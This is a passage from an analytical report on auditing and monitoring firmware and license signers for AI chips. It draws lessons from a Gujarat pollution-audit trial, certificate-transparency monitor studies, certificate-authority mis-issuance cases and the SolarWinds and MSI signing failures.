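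Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the control factories without warning the auditors. For dust and soot from boilers, the control auditors reported 93 percent of factories within the legal limit, but only 41 percent of the repeat readings were within it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 84.5 percent of the auditors' readings were within the limits, compared with 55.7 percent of the colleges' readings.

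The gap was only 5.4 points at the treatment factories. Firms that worked for both groups reported more violations at treatment factories than at control factories, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

The treatment factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The size of this effect depends on a few very dirty control factories, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings roughly halves it. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more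 than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, since treatment auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the bonuses began. But the bonuses began for the whole treatment group at once, so something else might have caused the increase. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

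### What a chip signer's audit could copy

Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly. Certificate authorities also hire their own WebTrust auditors. A chip signer's audit could avoid this arrangement at little cost if chip buyers paid into a common fund and a body independent of the signer set the fee and drew the auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms. A second team could repeat a random part of the auditor's work, for example by rereading the signature counter on the HSM or telephoning the hospital network named in a license application.

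Who should choose the auditor is less clear if a government regulator signs the licenses. The regulator in Gujarat had no stake in any one factory's results, but a regulator that chose its own auditor would have the same conflict of interest as a factory that did so. A legislature's audit office might choose the auditor instead or, under a treaty, the other governments might.

Rechecks would be less effective for chips than in Gujarat, where auditors lied often, because a chip signer's auditor might need to lie only once. If a second team rechecks one item in five, an auditor who invents ten readings has about an 89 percent chance of having at least one rechecked, while an auditor who hides one improper firmware file has a 20 percent chance of having that file rechecked. Bonuses for accuracy have a similar weakness, since an auditor who always reports that everything is fine will nearly always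 be right about a signer that rarely cheats.

The college staff could also take their own samples from the chimney. To measure as independently, a second team checking a chip signer would need access to the HSM's counter or to chips in use, because the signer's own list may be incomplete.

Random assignment also requires a pool of auditors. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, but few firms are likely to understand both signing procedures and chip firmware. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it probably does with firmware signers. They also note that large, well-known firms have more reputation to lose, but say recent American history suggests this is not enough to keep reports reliable.

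Finally, someone has to be able to act on a bad report. The Gujarat regulator, for example, had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the factories at least once in the year before the trial. But if a signer's public key is fixed in a million chips, the chips' owners cannot simply switch to another signer.

### Five certificate monitors in 2018 and 2019

Few website owners have the resources to read the certificate logs themselves. In the second half of 2018, the 50 main logs grew by about 7.8 million records, or 44 gigabytes, a day. Most owners therefore rely on outside monitors, which download the logs and let people search for certificates by website name.

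Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, tested five such services, run by crt.sh, SSLMate, Censys, Google and Facebook. They published an extended version in 2021 as *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency*. They searched each monitor for the certificates of 6,000 websites and obtained about 3 million records, covering 580,670 different certificates. No complete list existed, so they combined the results of all five monitors into a reference set and counted what each one had missed. This method doesn't count a missing certificate if all five monitors missed it.

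For the thousand most popular websites, Censys missed 12.6 percent of the reference set, crt.sh 14.4 percent, Facebook 34 percent, SSLMate 47.1 percent and Google 52.3 percent. The monitors did much better for obscure websites with few certificates, missing between 0.2 percent (Censys) and 6.7 percent (Google) in the least popular group. All five monitors found the certificate of every popular website that had only one.

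Li and colleagues also ran a smaller test that did not need a reference set. They obtained 102 certificates for their own websites and searched the monitors for them. Four monitors returned all 102 within eight hours of logging. Facebook's monitor was still missing 21 of them three to four weeks after they were issued.

Every certificate that crt.sh, SSLMate or Censys missed was in at least one log that the monitor read, so reading too few logs was not the main cause. Some records had waited more than a year in crt.sh's queue, and Censys had lost data while moving its systems. Google traced about 86 percent of its missing certificates to a fault in handling precertificates, which are versions that a certificate authority logs before issuing the final certificate. It fixed the fault in July 2019.

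The figure for SSLMate is probably wrong. When Kimura (*Reliability of Monitors*, 2023) asked a mailing list about the study, SSLMate's founder, Andrew Ayer, replied that the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page results. He said they had also counted precertificates that SSLMate deliberately leaves out when it returns the final certificate, and had never produced a valid certificate that was really missing. Ayer has an interest in defending SSLMate, but reading only first pages would explain why it appeared to miss 47.1 percent of certificates for popular websites and only 0.9 percent for the most obscure. Several of the same researchers later found no faults in SSLMate's service.

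### Six monitors over 52 days in 2020

Sun, Lin and colleagues published that later study, *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, in 2024, using data from 2020. They built a program called a watcher, which sends the same searches to several monitors and compares the results. From January 25 to March 16, 2020, it searched six monitors every day for the certificates of 3,996 websites and found 964,050 different certificates. Further experiments later that year brought the total to 8.26 million.

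The reference set again combined the results of all the monitors, this time across all 52 days. If a monitor missed a certificate on Monday but returned it on Friday, the watcher could tell that the monitor was late and had not lost the certificate. Certificates that only one or two monitors returned were probably irrelevant, so the set excluded them unless they were very new or short-lived.

| Monitor | Missed on at least one day | Never returned | Time for nearly all late certificates to appear |
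|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% | 6 days |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% | 2 days |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% | 15 days |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0% | 2 days |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% | 34 days or more |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% | 4 days |

The percentages in the first column overstate how badly the monitors performed, since they include certificates that a monitor missed only once. Most of the certificates SSLMate missed came from searches for two large websites, and each of these searches failed on one day with an error message. Users who see an error message know to try again, but they have no reason to doubt an incomplete list.

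Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to find what the missing certificates had in common, then investigated by hand and identified 14 potential faults. Entrust returned at most 5,000 results per search, which hid about 467,000 certificates belonging to 22 websites. Facebook lost certificates between pages of results. After the researchers reported this, Facebook fixed it but limited searches to the oldest 10,000 results, so a search for microsoft.com returned only expired certificates.

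An attacker could have exploited some of these faults. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, but browsers ignore case in domain names. An attacker with a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" could have used it against Facebook's visitors, and a search on Entrust for the normal spelling would not have found it.

Logs usually added a certificate within minutes, so most of the delay in detecting one came from the monitors. With a monitor as slow as Censys was in 2020, a smuggler could use up two of Petrie's roughly week-long licenses before anyone saw the first.

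### Newer evidence on monitors

These figures describe the services between 2018 and 2020, and some have changed a great deal since. Google told the researchers that its monitor was never meant for serious security analysis, and has since suspended it. The newer evidence is narrower. *Analyzing Compliance and Complications of Integrating Internationalized X.509 Certificates* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) showed that unusual international characters could mislead monitors and conceal certain forged certificates, but found no evidence that anyone had exploited such problems. *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs* (Ayer, December 2025) noted that crt.sh had still not picked up a certificate that SSLMate's monitor could supply, which suggests, though from only one certificate, that monitors still fall behind.

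One attentive reader can still catch many mistakes. In the blog post *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again*, Ayer reported finding 16 certificate authorities that had made logging mistakes within a week. These mistakes were easier to notice than a successful forgery, however, because some or all major browsers rejected the certificates.

### Whether a chip log would be easier to monitor

A firmware log would be much easier to read than the certificate logs. With only a few hundred entries a year, monitors could read them all without relying on a search service that might leave some out. Backlogs, page limits and strict search rules would hardly matter. Even a log of 60 million licenses a year would receive only about 164,000 a day, roughly a fortieth of the certificate logs' daily volume in 2018.

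But a chip log would probably have far fewer readers. Website owners have their own reasons to look for false certificates, and Sun and colleagues counted 12 outside monitors. Researchers found the faults above by comparing several monitors, which would be impossible if a chip log had only one. Even on the web, the Croatian authority Fina's improper certificates were in public logs for months before anyone reported them. A firmware log might go years without an improper entry, so its few readers could easily stop paying attention.

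Chip buyers could therefore pay for at least two independent monitors and compare their results every day. In the receipt system that Treitz and Künnemann propose, monitors could check one another, or outsiders could test them at random. Comparing results would expose a monitor that had skipped an entry, but it would not help if both monitors mistook an improper file for a normal release.

### Testing the checkers with planted entries

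None of these experiments tested whether a checker would find one carefully hidden improper item. The Gujarat auditors dealt with routine violations, which made up more than 40 percent of readings at the control factories. The monitor studies tested whether searches returned certificates, but not whether a website's owner would recognize a false one and act on it.

An independent body could run this kind of test on a chip signer's auditors and monitors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Li and colleagues suggest that certificate authorities regularly issue certificates for test websites and check how soon the monitors return them. For chips, the body could ask the signer to issue a license with false customer details for a chip ID that does not exist.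 No real chip would accept the license, but a good auditor or monitor should notice it. Test firmware would be riskier because real chips would run it, so the body could use a harmless existing release with an unannounced version number.

If a monitor reported all 30 planted licenses, the body could be about 95 percent confident that the monitor misses fewer than one in ten licenses of that kind. A dishonest signer might claim that a real improper license was a planted one. To prevent this, the body could publish a hash of its list of planted licenses before the test and reveal the list afterward.

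## The record of web certificate authorities

Certificate authorities (CAs) have signed many certificates that the rules did not allow, which browser makers call mis-issuance. Several cases are documented well enough to tell whether an auditor, a log or somebody else noticed first. Like a chip-license signer, a CA signs large numbers of messages, each naming one party, and millions of devices accept its signatures. Firmware signing is less similar, because a chipmaker releases firmware rarely and for a whole model of chip at once. A false certificate also has an obvious victim in the website's owner, while a license signed for a smuggler may harm nobody who would think to look for it.

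### DigiNotar, 2011

In July 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, to sign at least 531 false certificates, including one that covered every Google website. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack for the security company Fox-IT in *Black Tulip*. The intruder broke into a public web server on June 17, reached the part of the network that held the CA servers on July 1, and signed the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar kept its private keys in HSMs, which could sign only after staff activated a key with a smart card. But some servers were automatically signing lists of canceled certificates, so their keys must have been active, and the intruder could use them too. DigiNotar could produce almost no records of when staff used the cards.

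At the time, DigiNotar had an auditor's statement of conformity, dated November 1, 2010 and valid for three years. IJzinga and Vlug (2012), in *Evaluatie PKI*, an evaluation for the Dutch government, could not determine whether the auditor had examined the weak defenses and judged them adequate, because the audit report was confidential and listed only departures from the standards. Audits under the Dutch scheme assessed a CA's management system (its procedures and responsibilities) and examined its computers only by sampling. The regulator, Opta, relied on the auditors' statements and until 2011 assigned less than a third of one full-time post to supervising the scheme.

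DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on July 19, nine days after the first was issued. A daily automated test had stopped working, and when staff restored it, they saw that the certificates issued did not match the company's administrative records. Staff canceled the false certificates they could find but missed the one for Google. The company hired a security firm but did not tell the auditor or the government. By the end of July, it believed the danger had passed.

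On August 28, seven weeks after the first false certificate, a customer of an Iranian internet provider posted a warning that Google's Chrome browser had displayed. By then an attacker had been using the false Google certificate for weeks to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran. Nobody established how many false certificates existed. DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs of tampering and serial numbers that matched no known certificate. An auditor reading those logs in August could not have relied on them.

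An intruder could do the same at a chipmaker by reaching the release network and getting firmware signed for one cloud company's chips, without taking the key out of its HSM. DigiNotar's restored test was roughly equivalent to an auditor comparing an HSM's signature counter with the list of releases. It was the fastest check in the affair, and would probably have been faster if it had been working on July 10. But it alerted only DigiNotar, which kept quiet.

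The public could not judge the audit afterward. Schultze (2011), in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, a discussion on Mozilla's mailing list, asked whether Mozilla would keep accepting audits from PricewaterhouseCoopers, which had vouched for DigiNotar's controls. Another participant, Jean-Marc Desperrier, said the audit criteria might let a CA with serious weaknesses pass, DigiNotar might have hidden something, or the auditor might have done poor work. Each problem would need a different remedy, and a public statement of one or two pages was not enough to show which had occurred.

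In the same discussion, Florian Weimer proposed that CAs publish every certificate they issue, and considered this much easier than judging an audit. Eddy Nigg, who ran the CA StartCom, replied that CAs would probably not agree to disclose their entire customer base. CAs later had to do so under Certificate Transparency. Chip buyers are likely to raise the same objection to a log of licenses.

### Pinned keys in browsers

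Chrome caught the false DigiNotar certificate because of key pinning. Normally a browser accepts a certificate for any website from any CA on its list, so DigiNotar could issue one for Google's website even though Google was not its customer. The certificate passed the browser's usual checks because it named the right website, had not expired, and carried signatures that led back to a listed CA.

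With pinning, the browser's makers also build in a short list of acceptable keys for a particular website. After the ordinary tests, the browser compares the keys behind the certificate with this list and rejects the certificate if none match. From version 13 of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, only a very small set of CAs could vouch for Gmail, according to a statement quoted by a reader under Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011), and DigiNotar was not among them.

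Pinning exposed another false Google certificate in December 2012. TurkTrust, a Turkish CA, had applied a setting from its test system to its live one and accidentally given two customers intermediate certificates, which let them sign certificates for any website. According to SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures*, one of the two went unused for sixteen months before someone forged a certificate for google.com with it. Pinning catches a false certificate only when someone uses it, so it gave no warning of TurkTrust's mistake during those sixteen months.

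Pins also protect only the websites on the list, and only for people who use that browser. Several Iranians complained under Google's post that American sanctions kept them from downloading Chrome. Most of the people whose traffic the attacker intercepted probably saw no warning, and a report from one Chrome user ended the attack.

A chip buyer could do something similar by keeping its own list of the firmware hashes it has approved and comparing them with the attestations from its chips. This would expose firmware that a chipmaker had signed for that buyer's data center under a secret order, even if the signature was valid and the firmware appeared in no log. It would not help against a smuggler, who owns the chips and wants the improper firmware. In that case, an outside checker would have to keep the list and receive the attestations.

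### CNNIC and MCS Holdings, 2015

In March 2015, CNNIC, which manages China's internet domain, signed an intermediate certificate for MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company. The certificate had no restrictions, and MCS used it to forge certificates for Google's websites and probably others.

Browsers required regular audits of CNNIC, but nobody could have usefully audited MCS. SSLMate, which sells log monitoring and so has some interest in CAs' failures, records that MCS had no statement of its practices and no technical infrastructure for running a CA. CNNIC had broken its own published rules by giving MCS an intermediate certificate. An audit of CNNIC might eventually have found this violation, since there are few enough intermediate certificates for an auditor to examine every one.

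Google learned of the forged certificates on March 20, within days of CNNIC signing the intermediate certificate. It did not explain exactly how it found them, but Chrome and recent versions of Firefox had pinned keys for Google's websites and would have rejected the forgeries. The intermediate certificate was valid for only two weeks, so a yearly audit would have reported it long after it expired.

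A regulator would run the same risk if it let a distributor or a partner country sign licenses under its authority. The regulator's log would then record only the delegation, not the licenses the distributor went on to sign. Chips would have to require an inclusion proof for every license, whoever signed it. The regulator could also limit each delegation to a stated range of chip IDs, just as MCS could have been restricted to its own websites.

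### WoSign, 2015 and 2016

WoSign, a Chinese CA, issued certificates in 2015 to people who had not shown that they controlled the websites, because of two flaws in its checks. One flaw let an ordinary user of a shared computer pass its test of control for the whole domain, and a researcher used it to get a certificate for a university. The other let someone who controlled part of a domain get a certificate for all of it. Stephen Schrauger, who administered med.ucf.edu at the University of Central Florida, discovered this flaw by accident after receiving a certificate for www.ucf.edu, and then obtained two certificates for GitHub, a code-sharing website, to demonstrate the problem.

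WoSign's annual audit mentioned neither incident, according to SSLMate. The people who found the incidents had told WoSign about both, but WoSign did not inform the browser makers, and the public heard nothing until a year later. WoSign also never discovered the certificate for www.ucf.edu, which came from the same flaw as the GitHub certificates it knew about.

How long detection takes depends on who needs to find out. WoSign, a certificate authority, could cancel a certificate as soon as someone reported it, but only the browser makers could act against WoSign itself, and they didn't find out for a year. In 2016, Mozilla also concluded that WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on SHA-1, an outdated hash function. Backdating is possible because certificate authorities set the dates on the certificates they issue.

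The equivalent for chips would be a regulator whose website accepts any employee's email address as proof that a hospital network has applied for licenses. An honest employee reports the flaw, and the regulator cancels that employee's license, fixes the website and tells nobody. An auditor who samples a few dozen licenses out of millions will almost certainly miss any others issued wrongly, and the cancellation may be the only trace of the flaw in the regulator's records.

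### Symantec's test certificates, 2009 to 2015

Symantec, an American security company, was one of the largest CAs. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* documents that from April 2009 to September 2015, Symantec staff signed test certificates on the live system for domains the company did not own. SSLMate counts over 100 of these certificates, for 76 domains. Staff signed many more for unregistered domains, which the rules allowed until April 2014. Some testers had old tools that could request certificates without review, and the staff responsible for verifying applications sometimes skipped steps when the request came from a colleague.

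Symantec's audits for the year to November 2015 reported these certificates, but Google had already discovered the problem that September, when its log monitor detected a Symantec certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. This certificate was only days old, while the first of the test certificates dated back more than six years. Logging largely explains why the google.com certificate was found so much sooner. Chrome had begun that year to require logging for extended validation certificates, for which the CA checks the applicant's identity more thoroughly, and the google.com certificate was one of these.

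Symantec dismissed three employees and published a final report, then had to revise it repeatedly as it found more certificates. Outsiders had found one bad certificate in the log, but Symantec found the rest only through an internal investigation.

This is one of the easiest failures to imagine at a chipmaker. Engineers who want to test a new build on production chips must have it signed with the production key, because those chips accept no other. The signed build might have debugging functions switched on or the usage meter switched off. Nobody would intend harm, but if the file leaked, every chip of that model would accept it.

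### Symantec's partners, 2010 to 2017

Symantec also allowed four partner companies to approve certificates that it signed. In January 2017, Ayer of SSLMate searched the logs and found over 100 Symantec certificates that nobody had properly checked, including some for example.com that the domain's owner had not authorized. The certificates were traced to CrossCert, a partner in South Korea. Mozilla counts 127 confirmed mis-issuances by CrossCert, the earliest from January 2010, so the longest delay between issuance and discovery was about seven years. Some of the certificates contained misspelled domain names or the word "test" in place of a company's details.

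Symantec supervised its partners mainly through audits. It argued that these should have been enough, and that CrossCert's auditor had missed some of the problems, while others had occurred too long ago or too recently for the audit to catch. Mozilla was not persuaded, because the audits had obvious defects that Symantec could have seen by reading them. To save money, CrossCert had excluded from its audit some of the Symantec keys under which it could issue certificates. Certisur had never been audited against the rules for website certificates. Certsuperior had used an unlicensed auditor until 2016.

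CrossCert's employees could also override warnings in Symantec's issuing system, and Symantec had no procedure for reviewing the records of these overrides. Those records would have been a better place to look for problems than a random sample, since each override followed a warning.

Symantec's certificates did not state which partner had approved them. Symantec ended its partner program and set out to recheck more than 10,000 certificates from one partner, CrossCert. For the more than 20,000 from its other partners, it relied on those partners' own records to decide which had been poorly checked. A chip regulator might well delegate customer checks to distributors, who know the local market. If its licenses omitted the distributor's name, an outsider who found one bad license could not search the log for others from the same distributor.

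### Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1, 2024 to 2025

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian state agency that runs a certificate authority, signed twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare uses this internet address for a service that looks up the addresses of websites. Someone who had such a certificate and its private key, and who could intercept traffic between users and Cloudflare, could have impersonated the service and seen which websites people were visiting. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its system. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

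Windows trusted Fina's certificates, but Chrome, Firefox and Apple's devices did not. Microsoft requires a positive audit result for every CA key it accepts, so Fina had presumably passed its audits. Outsiders who had read the logs reported the certificates at the start of September 2025, about eighteen months after the first one became public.

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice the certificates, because it operates certificate logs and offers its customers alerts about new certificates. It later gave three reasons for missing them. Its alert system did not cover certificates for bare numerical addresses like 1.1.1.1. For ordinary domain names, it had not built good enough filters, and it managed too many names for its staff to review every alert by hand. Because of this noise, it had not switched on alerts for all of its own domains. The certificates were in the logs, but no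 alert about them reached anyone at Cloudflare. The faults of outside search services described earlier were not the cause.

Fina's certificates may also have gone unnoticed partly because few systems trusted Fina, so people who monitor certificates for Chrome or Firefox had little reason to look at it. It was partly luck that the certificates were public at all. Microsoft's program did not require logging when researchers compared the main programs in 2019, but Fina seems to have logged its certificates routinely.

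A large cloud company with hundreds of thousands of chips could easily repeat Cloudflare's mistake. It might receive an alert for every weekly license, find that nearly all were its own renewals, and turn the alerts off. Or it might search the log for its company name when the log lists only chip IDs. To be useful, its software would have to compare every new license with the company's own applications and show staff only those that did not match. This would not catch licenses for smuggled chips, because no honest company would have those chips on its list.

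### How many incidents CAs report themselves

Cases chosen for their fame cannot show what usually happens. In *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, Serrano, Hadan and Camp examined more than 1,300 entries, mostly from Mozilla's public bug tracker, and kept 379 with good evidence that a CA, one of its partners or an auditor was at fault. Nearly all date from 2008 to early 2019. They recorded each incident's type, its cause, and whether the CA had reported it unprompted.

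| Type of incident | Total | Reported by the CA |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate fields that broke the rules | 146 | 34 |
| Faulty information about canceled certificates | 39 | 6 |
| Wrong, misleading, late or missing audit report | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated or predictable serial numbers | 22 | 3 |
| Undisclosed intermediate CA | 19 | 4 |
| Possible false certificates | 18 | 5 |
| Confirmed false certificates | 12 | 0 |
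| CA or partner hacked | 11 | 3 |
| Everything else | 87 | 11 |
| All incidents | 379 | 67 |

CAs reported 67 of the 379 incidents, or 18 percent, but none of the twelve involving confirmed false certificates, the category that matters most for chips. Seven of those twelve came from poor checks on the applicant, two from weak security, two from software bugs and one from a business decision. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a license signer's weakest point may be the clerk who decides whether the hospital network is real, which better key security would not fix.

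CAs reported five of the 52 incidents in which they knowingly broke a rule for business reasons or for testing, compared with 24 of the 91 caused by software bugs. Of the 77 CAs and auditors in the study, 59 never reported an incident themselves. Serrano and colleagues regard this as a sign of poor practice, though they accept that a CA cannot report a problem it does not know about.

More recent reports mostly describe milder problems. Mozilla's tracker holds at least 141 incident reports from January and February 2026. Many concern wrong or late entries in the public records that CAs must keep about themselves, and others concern rules that a CA had written into its policy but not fully implemented in its issuing software. Most did not involve stolen keys. The rate of reports is far higher than in the earlier study, but CAs must now report many small faults within days, so the increase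 does not show that they have become worse at their work.

### Biases in the counts

These figures do not show whether audits or logs find more. Anyone can download a log and run a lint, a program that checks whether a certificate's contents follow the format rules. This makes format errors very easy to find, and they account for 39 percent of the incidents in the study. Ayer's later search of the logs for broken certificates also covered mistakes that software can recognize. Neither the study nor Ayer's search provides much evidence about correctly formatted certificates issued to the wrong person. For chips, a lint would catch a license with a negative allowance but would not detect that a license had been issued to a shell company.

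Logs also encourage CAs to report their own errors. Serrano and colleagues think that CAs report many format errors because they expect somebody to find them in the logs anyway, and because browser makers rarely punish such errors severely. If so, some self-reports were due to outside monitoring.

Audits probably get too little credit in public records, because a CA can correct a fault before the auditor writes the official report. *Misissuance of certificates* (Sleevi, 2016), a Google engineer's message to a mailing list, describes hearing of trial audits that found improper certificates, sometimes in large numbers. The CA canceled the certificates and changed its documents, and the auditor then approved the CA. Sleevi called this "ghost misissuance". In other cases, an outsider privately told the CA about a problem, but the audit report never mentioned it because the affected certificates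 were not in the auditor's sample. This evidence is second-hand and gives no counts, though WoSign's two unreported incidents are examples of the second kind of case.

A trial audit that leads to a repair has worked if the purpose of an audit is to get faults fixed. But the same audit has failed if the purpose is to tell outsiders what a signer has signed, and it may have made matters worse by producing a clean report about a signer that had recently made improper signatures. Sleevi suggested that auditors look harder at canceled certificates, since they may point to wider problems. An auditor of chip licenses could likewise start with those that the regulator had canceled or replaced.

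The study does not record who first discovered each incident, so an incident that the CA did not report was not necessarily missed by the auditor. The auditor may have found the problem first, or somebody else may have reported it before the next audit began. A CA's report may also pass on what its auditor found. One cause the study mentions, mis-issued certificates that were not in the sample provided to auditors, fits the earlier arithmetic on sampling.

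### What auditors found that logs could not show

Besides the test certificates, Symantec's audits for the year to November 2015 confirmed that unauthorized employees could issue certificates, that staff had not reviewed system logs, and that the company had not kept physical security records for long enough. The auditors also noted that it had not renewed background checks on trusted staff. These faults could exist without producing an improper certificate, so someone monitoring a public log might have found no sign of them. A comparable fault at a chip signer would be keeping the two smart cards in the same drawer.

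Symantec had given several large customers their own intermediate certificates, and its auditors reported two years in a row that some of these customers lacked proper audits. Auditors of Certsuperior, one of the four partners, found an insecure network, poorly trained staff issuing certificates, and unauthorized people with access. A log would have shown Certsuperior's certificates but not these problems.

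More recent audits are similarly detailed. In 2025, auditors found no anti-malware software on several servers at KPN, a Dutch telecommunications company that issues certificates under a government scheme. PKIoverheid, which runs the scheme, reported this to Mozilla. Another finding from the same audit concerned KPN's internal audits, and PKIoverheid entered the number of certificates affected as "N/A". Malware on a signing server could let an intruder get improper firmware signed, so missing anti-malware software is worth finding early.

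Internal checks can be even faster. In July 2016, Symantec staff were supposed to prepare some certificates for outside review without signing them, but unclear instructions led them to sign the certificates by mistake. Symantec promptly found the mistake through its own audit process, and the certificates never left the company. A log monitor could have reported such a mistake only after the certificates were published.

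In several of these cases, the auditors did their job and nobody acted on the result. Mozilla admits that it did not object to the findings in Symantec's 2015 audits when it received them. Symantec had Certsuperior repair its faults under a 90-day plan, but did not check whether the faults had led to improper certificates until it closed the partner program. In the Netherlands, IJzinga and Vlug found that in practice a CA did not lose its statement of conformity for departing from the standards, and that one important system component had sometimes lacked a proper configuration for years.

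A signer can also arrange its audits so that the results look better. Symantec split 2016 into two audit periods of about six months each. The reports for the first period contained many or all of the previous year's problems, and those for the second were mostly clean. Mozilla suspected that Symantec did this to avoid a critical report covering the whole year. Symantec's main audit reports also left out the shortcomings of its partners' audits. A chip buyer would therefore have to read the reports for every period and every delegated signer, and check that they covered every key.

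### Who can remove a signer

CAs submit to audits and logging largely because browser makers can stop accepting their certificates. Serrano and colleagues explain that Microsoft, Apple, Google and Mozilla each reserve the right to remove a CA at their own discretion. These companies can also impose conditions on a CA without removing it. After the test certificates were discovered, Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued, which is probably one reason Ayer could find the CrossCert certificates in the logs.

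Browser makers' threat to stop trusting a certificate authority is credible because they have carried it out. Most of them stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of the public warning, and a court declared the company bankrupt on September 20, 2011. They later did the same to CNNIC, WoSign and Symantec. Websites could buy new certificates elsewhere, and an ordinary browser update was enough to make the old ones useless.

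Even so, removal was slow when many people depended on the CA. Customs clearance at the port of Rotterdam and communication between Dutch lawyers and courts relied on DigiNotar certificates. According to IJzinga and Vlug, the government arranged for Microsoft to delay its update in the Netherlands and kept part of the bankrupt company running for the tax authority. Symantec was much larger, and the browser makers gave its customers more time. Firefox planned to reject Symantec's older certificates in May 2018 and the rest, with some exceptions, in October, more than a year and a half after the CrossCert discovery.

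UniCredit, an Italian bank with an intermediate certificate from Symantec, shows why an order to stop signing is not enough. Symantec told the bank to issue no more certificates but left the intermediate valid so that the bank could keep publishing its list of canceled certificates. In October 2016, UniCredit issued another certificate anyway, and Symantec canceled the intermediate only after that.

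It is much harder to say who could remove a chip signer, because no equivalent of the browser maker sits between the signer and the chips already sold. Customers could refuse to buy the next model, but they would still have the old chips. A government could order a chipmaker in its jurisdiction to hand over the signing key or replace the people who use it, unless the government itself is behind the improper signatures.

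In Petrie's 2024 licensing design, the chipmaker could remove the regulator by replacing its key, but the regulator could not remove the chipmaker. If the regulator lost its authority before a successor was ready, honest owners' chips would stop working as their allowances ran out, much like the trouble at Rotterdam but on a larger scale. Withdrawing trust gradually, as with Symantec, would require a cutoff that the old signer could not evade. That cutoff could be based on an entry's position in a witnessed log rather than a date written by the signer, which could be falsified, as WoSign's backdating shows.

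New chips could store the public keys of several firmware signers, with a fuse for each key that permanently disables it when blown. Somebody would need the authority to blow the fuse. If a signer has to approve its own removal, it can refuse. If the chip's owner can remove a signer alone, a smuggler could disable whichever signer enforces the license check. The other signers could decide by majority, as long as the remaining keys were enough to keep the chips running. They would also need a way to deliver the order to chips whose owners did not want it.

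## Failures of firmware and software signers

Unlike a certificate authority, a chipmaker or software company mostly signs its own programs, and no outside customer has a list of what it meant to release. The failures below are therefore more relevant to firmware signing than the failures of certificate authorities.

Improper firmware signatures can also last longer than improper website certificates. Browsers reject a website certificate once it has expired, but devices do not always act on the dates in firmware certificates. In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Matrosov and Pagani (2025) checked 21,610 firmware images that contained a certificate for one of Intel's integrity checks. The certificate had expired in over 67 percent of them. Matrosov and Pagani did not consider this dangerous in itself, but it suggests that nobody should rely on an improper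 firmware signature to expire.

To stop a PC from starting a program with a valid signature, someone has to add the program to a list of banned ones. Microsoft and the UEFI Forum, the industry body behind the standard for PC startup firmware, each distribute such a list. Matrosov and Pagani found that the Forum's list lacked some of Microsoft's entries. Devices that used the Forum's list were open to a publicly known attack for more than six months.

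Firmware makers have no public incident register like Mozilla's, and customers may learn of a flaw long after the maker does. *Raising the Bar*, an opinion piece from Unmitigated Risk, criticizes a UEFI Forum proposal to wait 300 days after a report before telling customers. Most of what the public knows about these failures therefore comes from the people who discovered them, and is not enough to determine how often signers fail.

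### An improper update with a valid signature

In 2020, hackers put malicious code into Orion, a network monitoring program sold by the American company SolarWinds, by tampering with the automated build process that turns its source code into a finished program. SolarWinds then signed the altered program and sent it out as a normal update. The security company FireEye uncovered the attack, and its report, *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, describes a backdoor (a hidden way in) inside a component that carried SolarWinds' signature. MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* attributes the attack to a group known as APT29.

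The SolarWinds attack was the second of the seven failures, in which an intruder gets improper code signed through the normal process. SolarWinds released the affected updates between March and June 2020 and believed they had reached 18,000 customers, according to the SANS Institute's *What you need to know about the SolarWinds supply chain attack*. FireEye exposed the attack in mid-December, about nine months after the first update. The SANS Institute expected little benefit from revoking SolarWinds' certificate right away, presumably because the malicious code had been on customers' machines for months.

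SolarWinds later called the tool that inserted the code "highly sophisticated and novel". It had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also pointed out that its build process was common. A chipmaker's build server would be just as attractive a target, because one change there would reach every chip whose owner installed the next release.

### Stolen firmware keys

In April 2023, an extortion gang attacked MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and released 1.5 terabytes of its files. The files included private keys, which Matrosov and Pagani list. Four keys were for Boot Guard, Intel's check on startup firmware, and affected 116 MSI devices. Another 27 keys were for signing firmware images for 57 products, and one Intel key affected 14 devices from several manufacturers.

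This was a plain case of key theft, the first of the seven failures. Nobody had to detect it because the thieves published what they had taken. Thieves who wanted to use the keys themselves would have kept quiet, so the case does not show how long a secret theft could go undetected.

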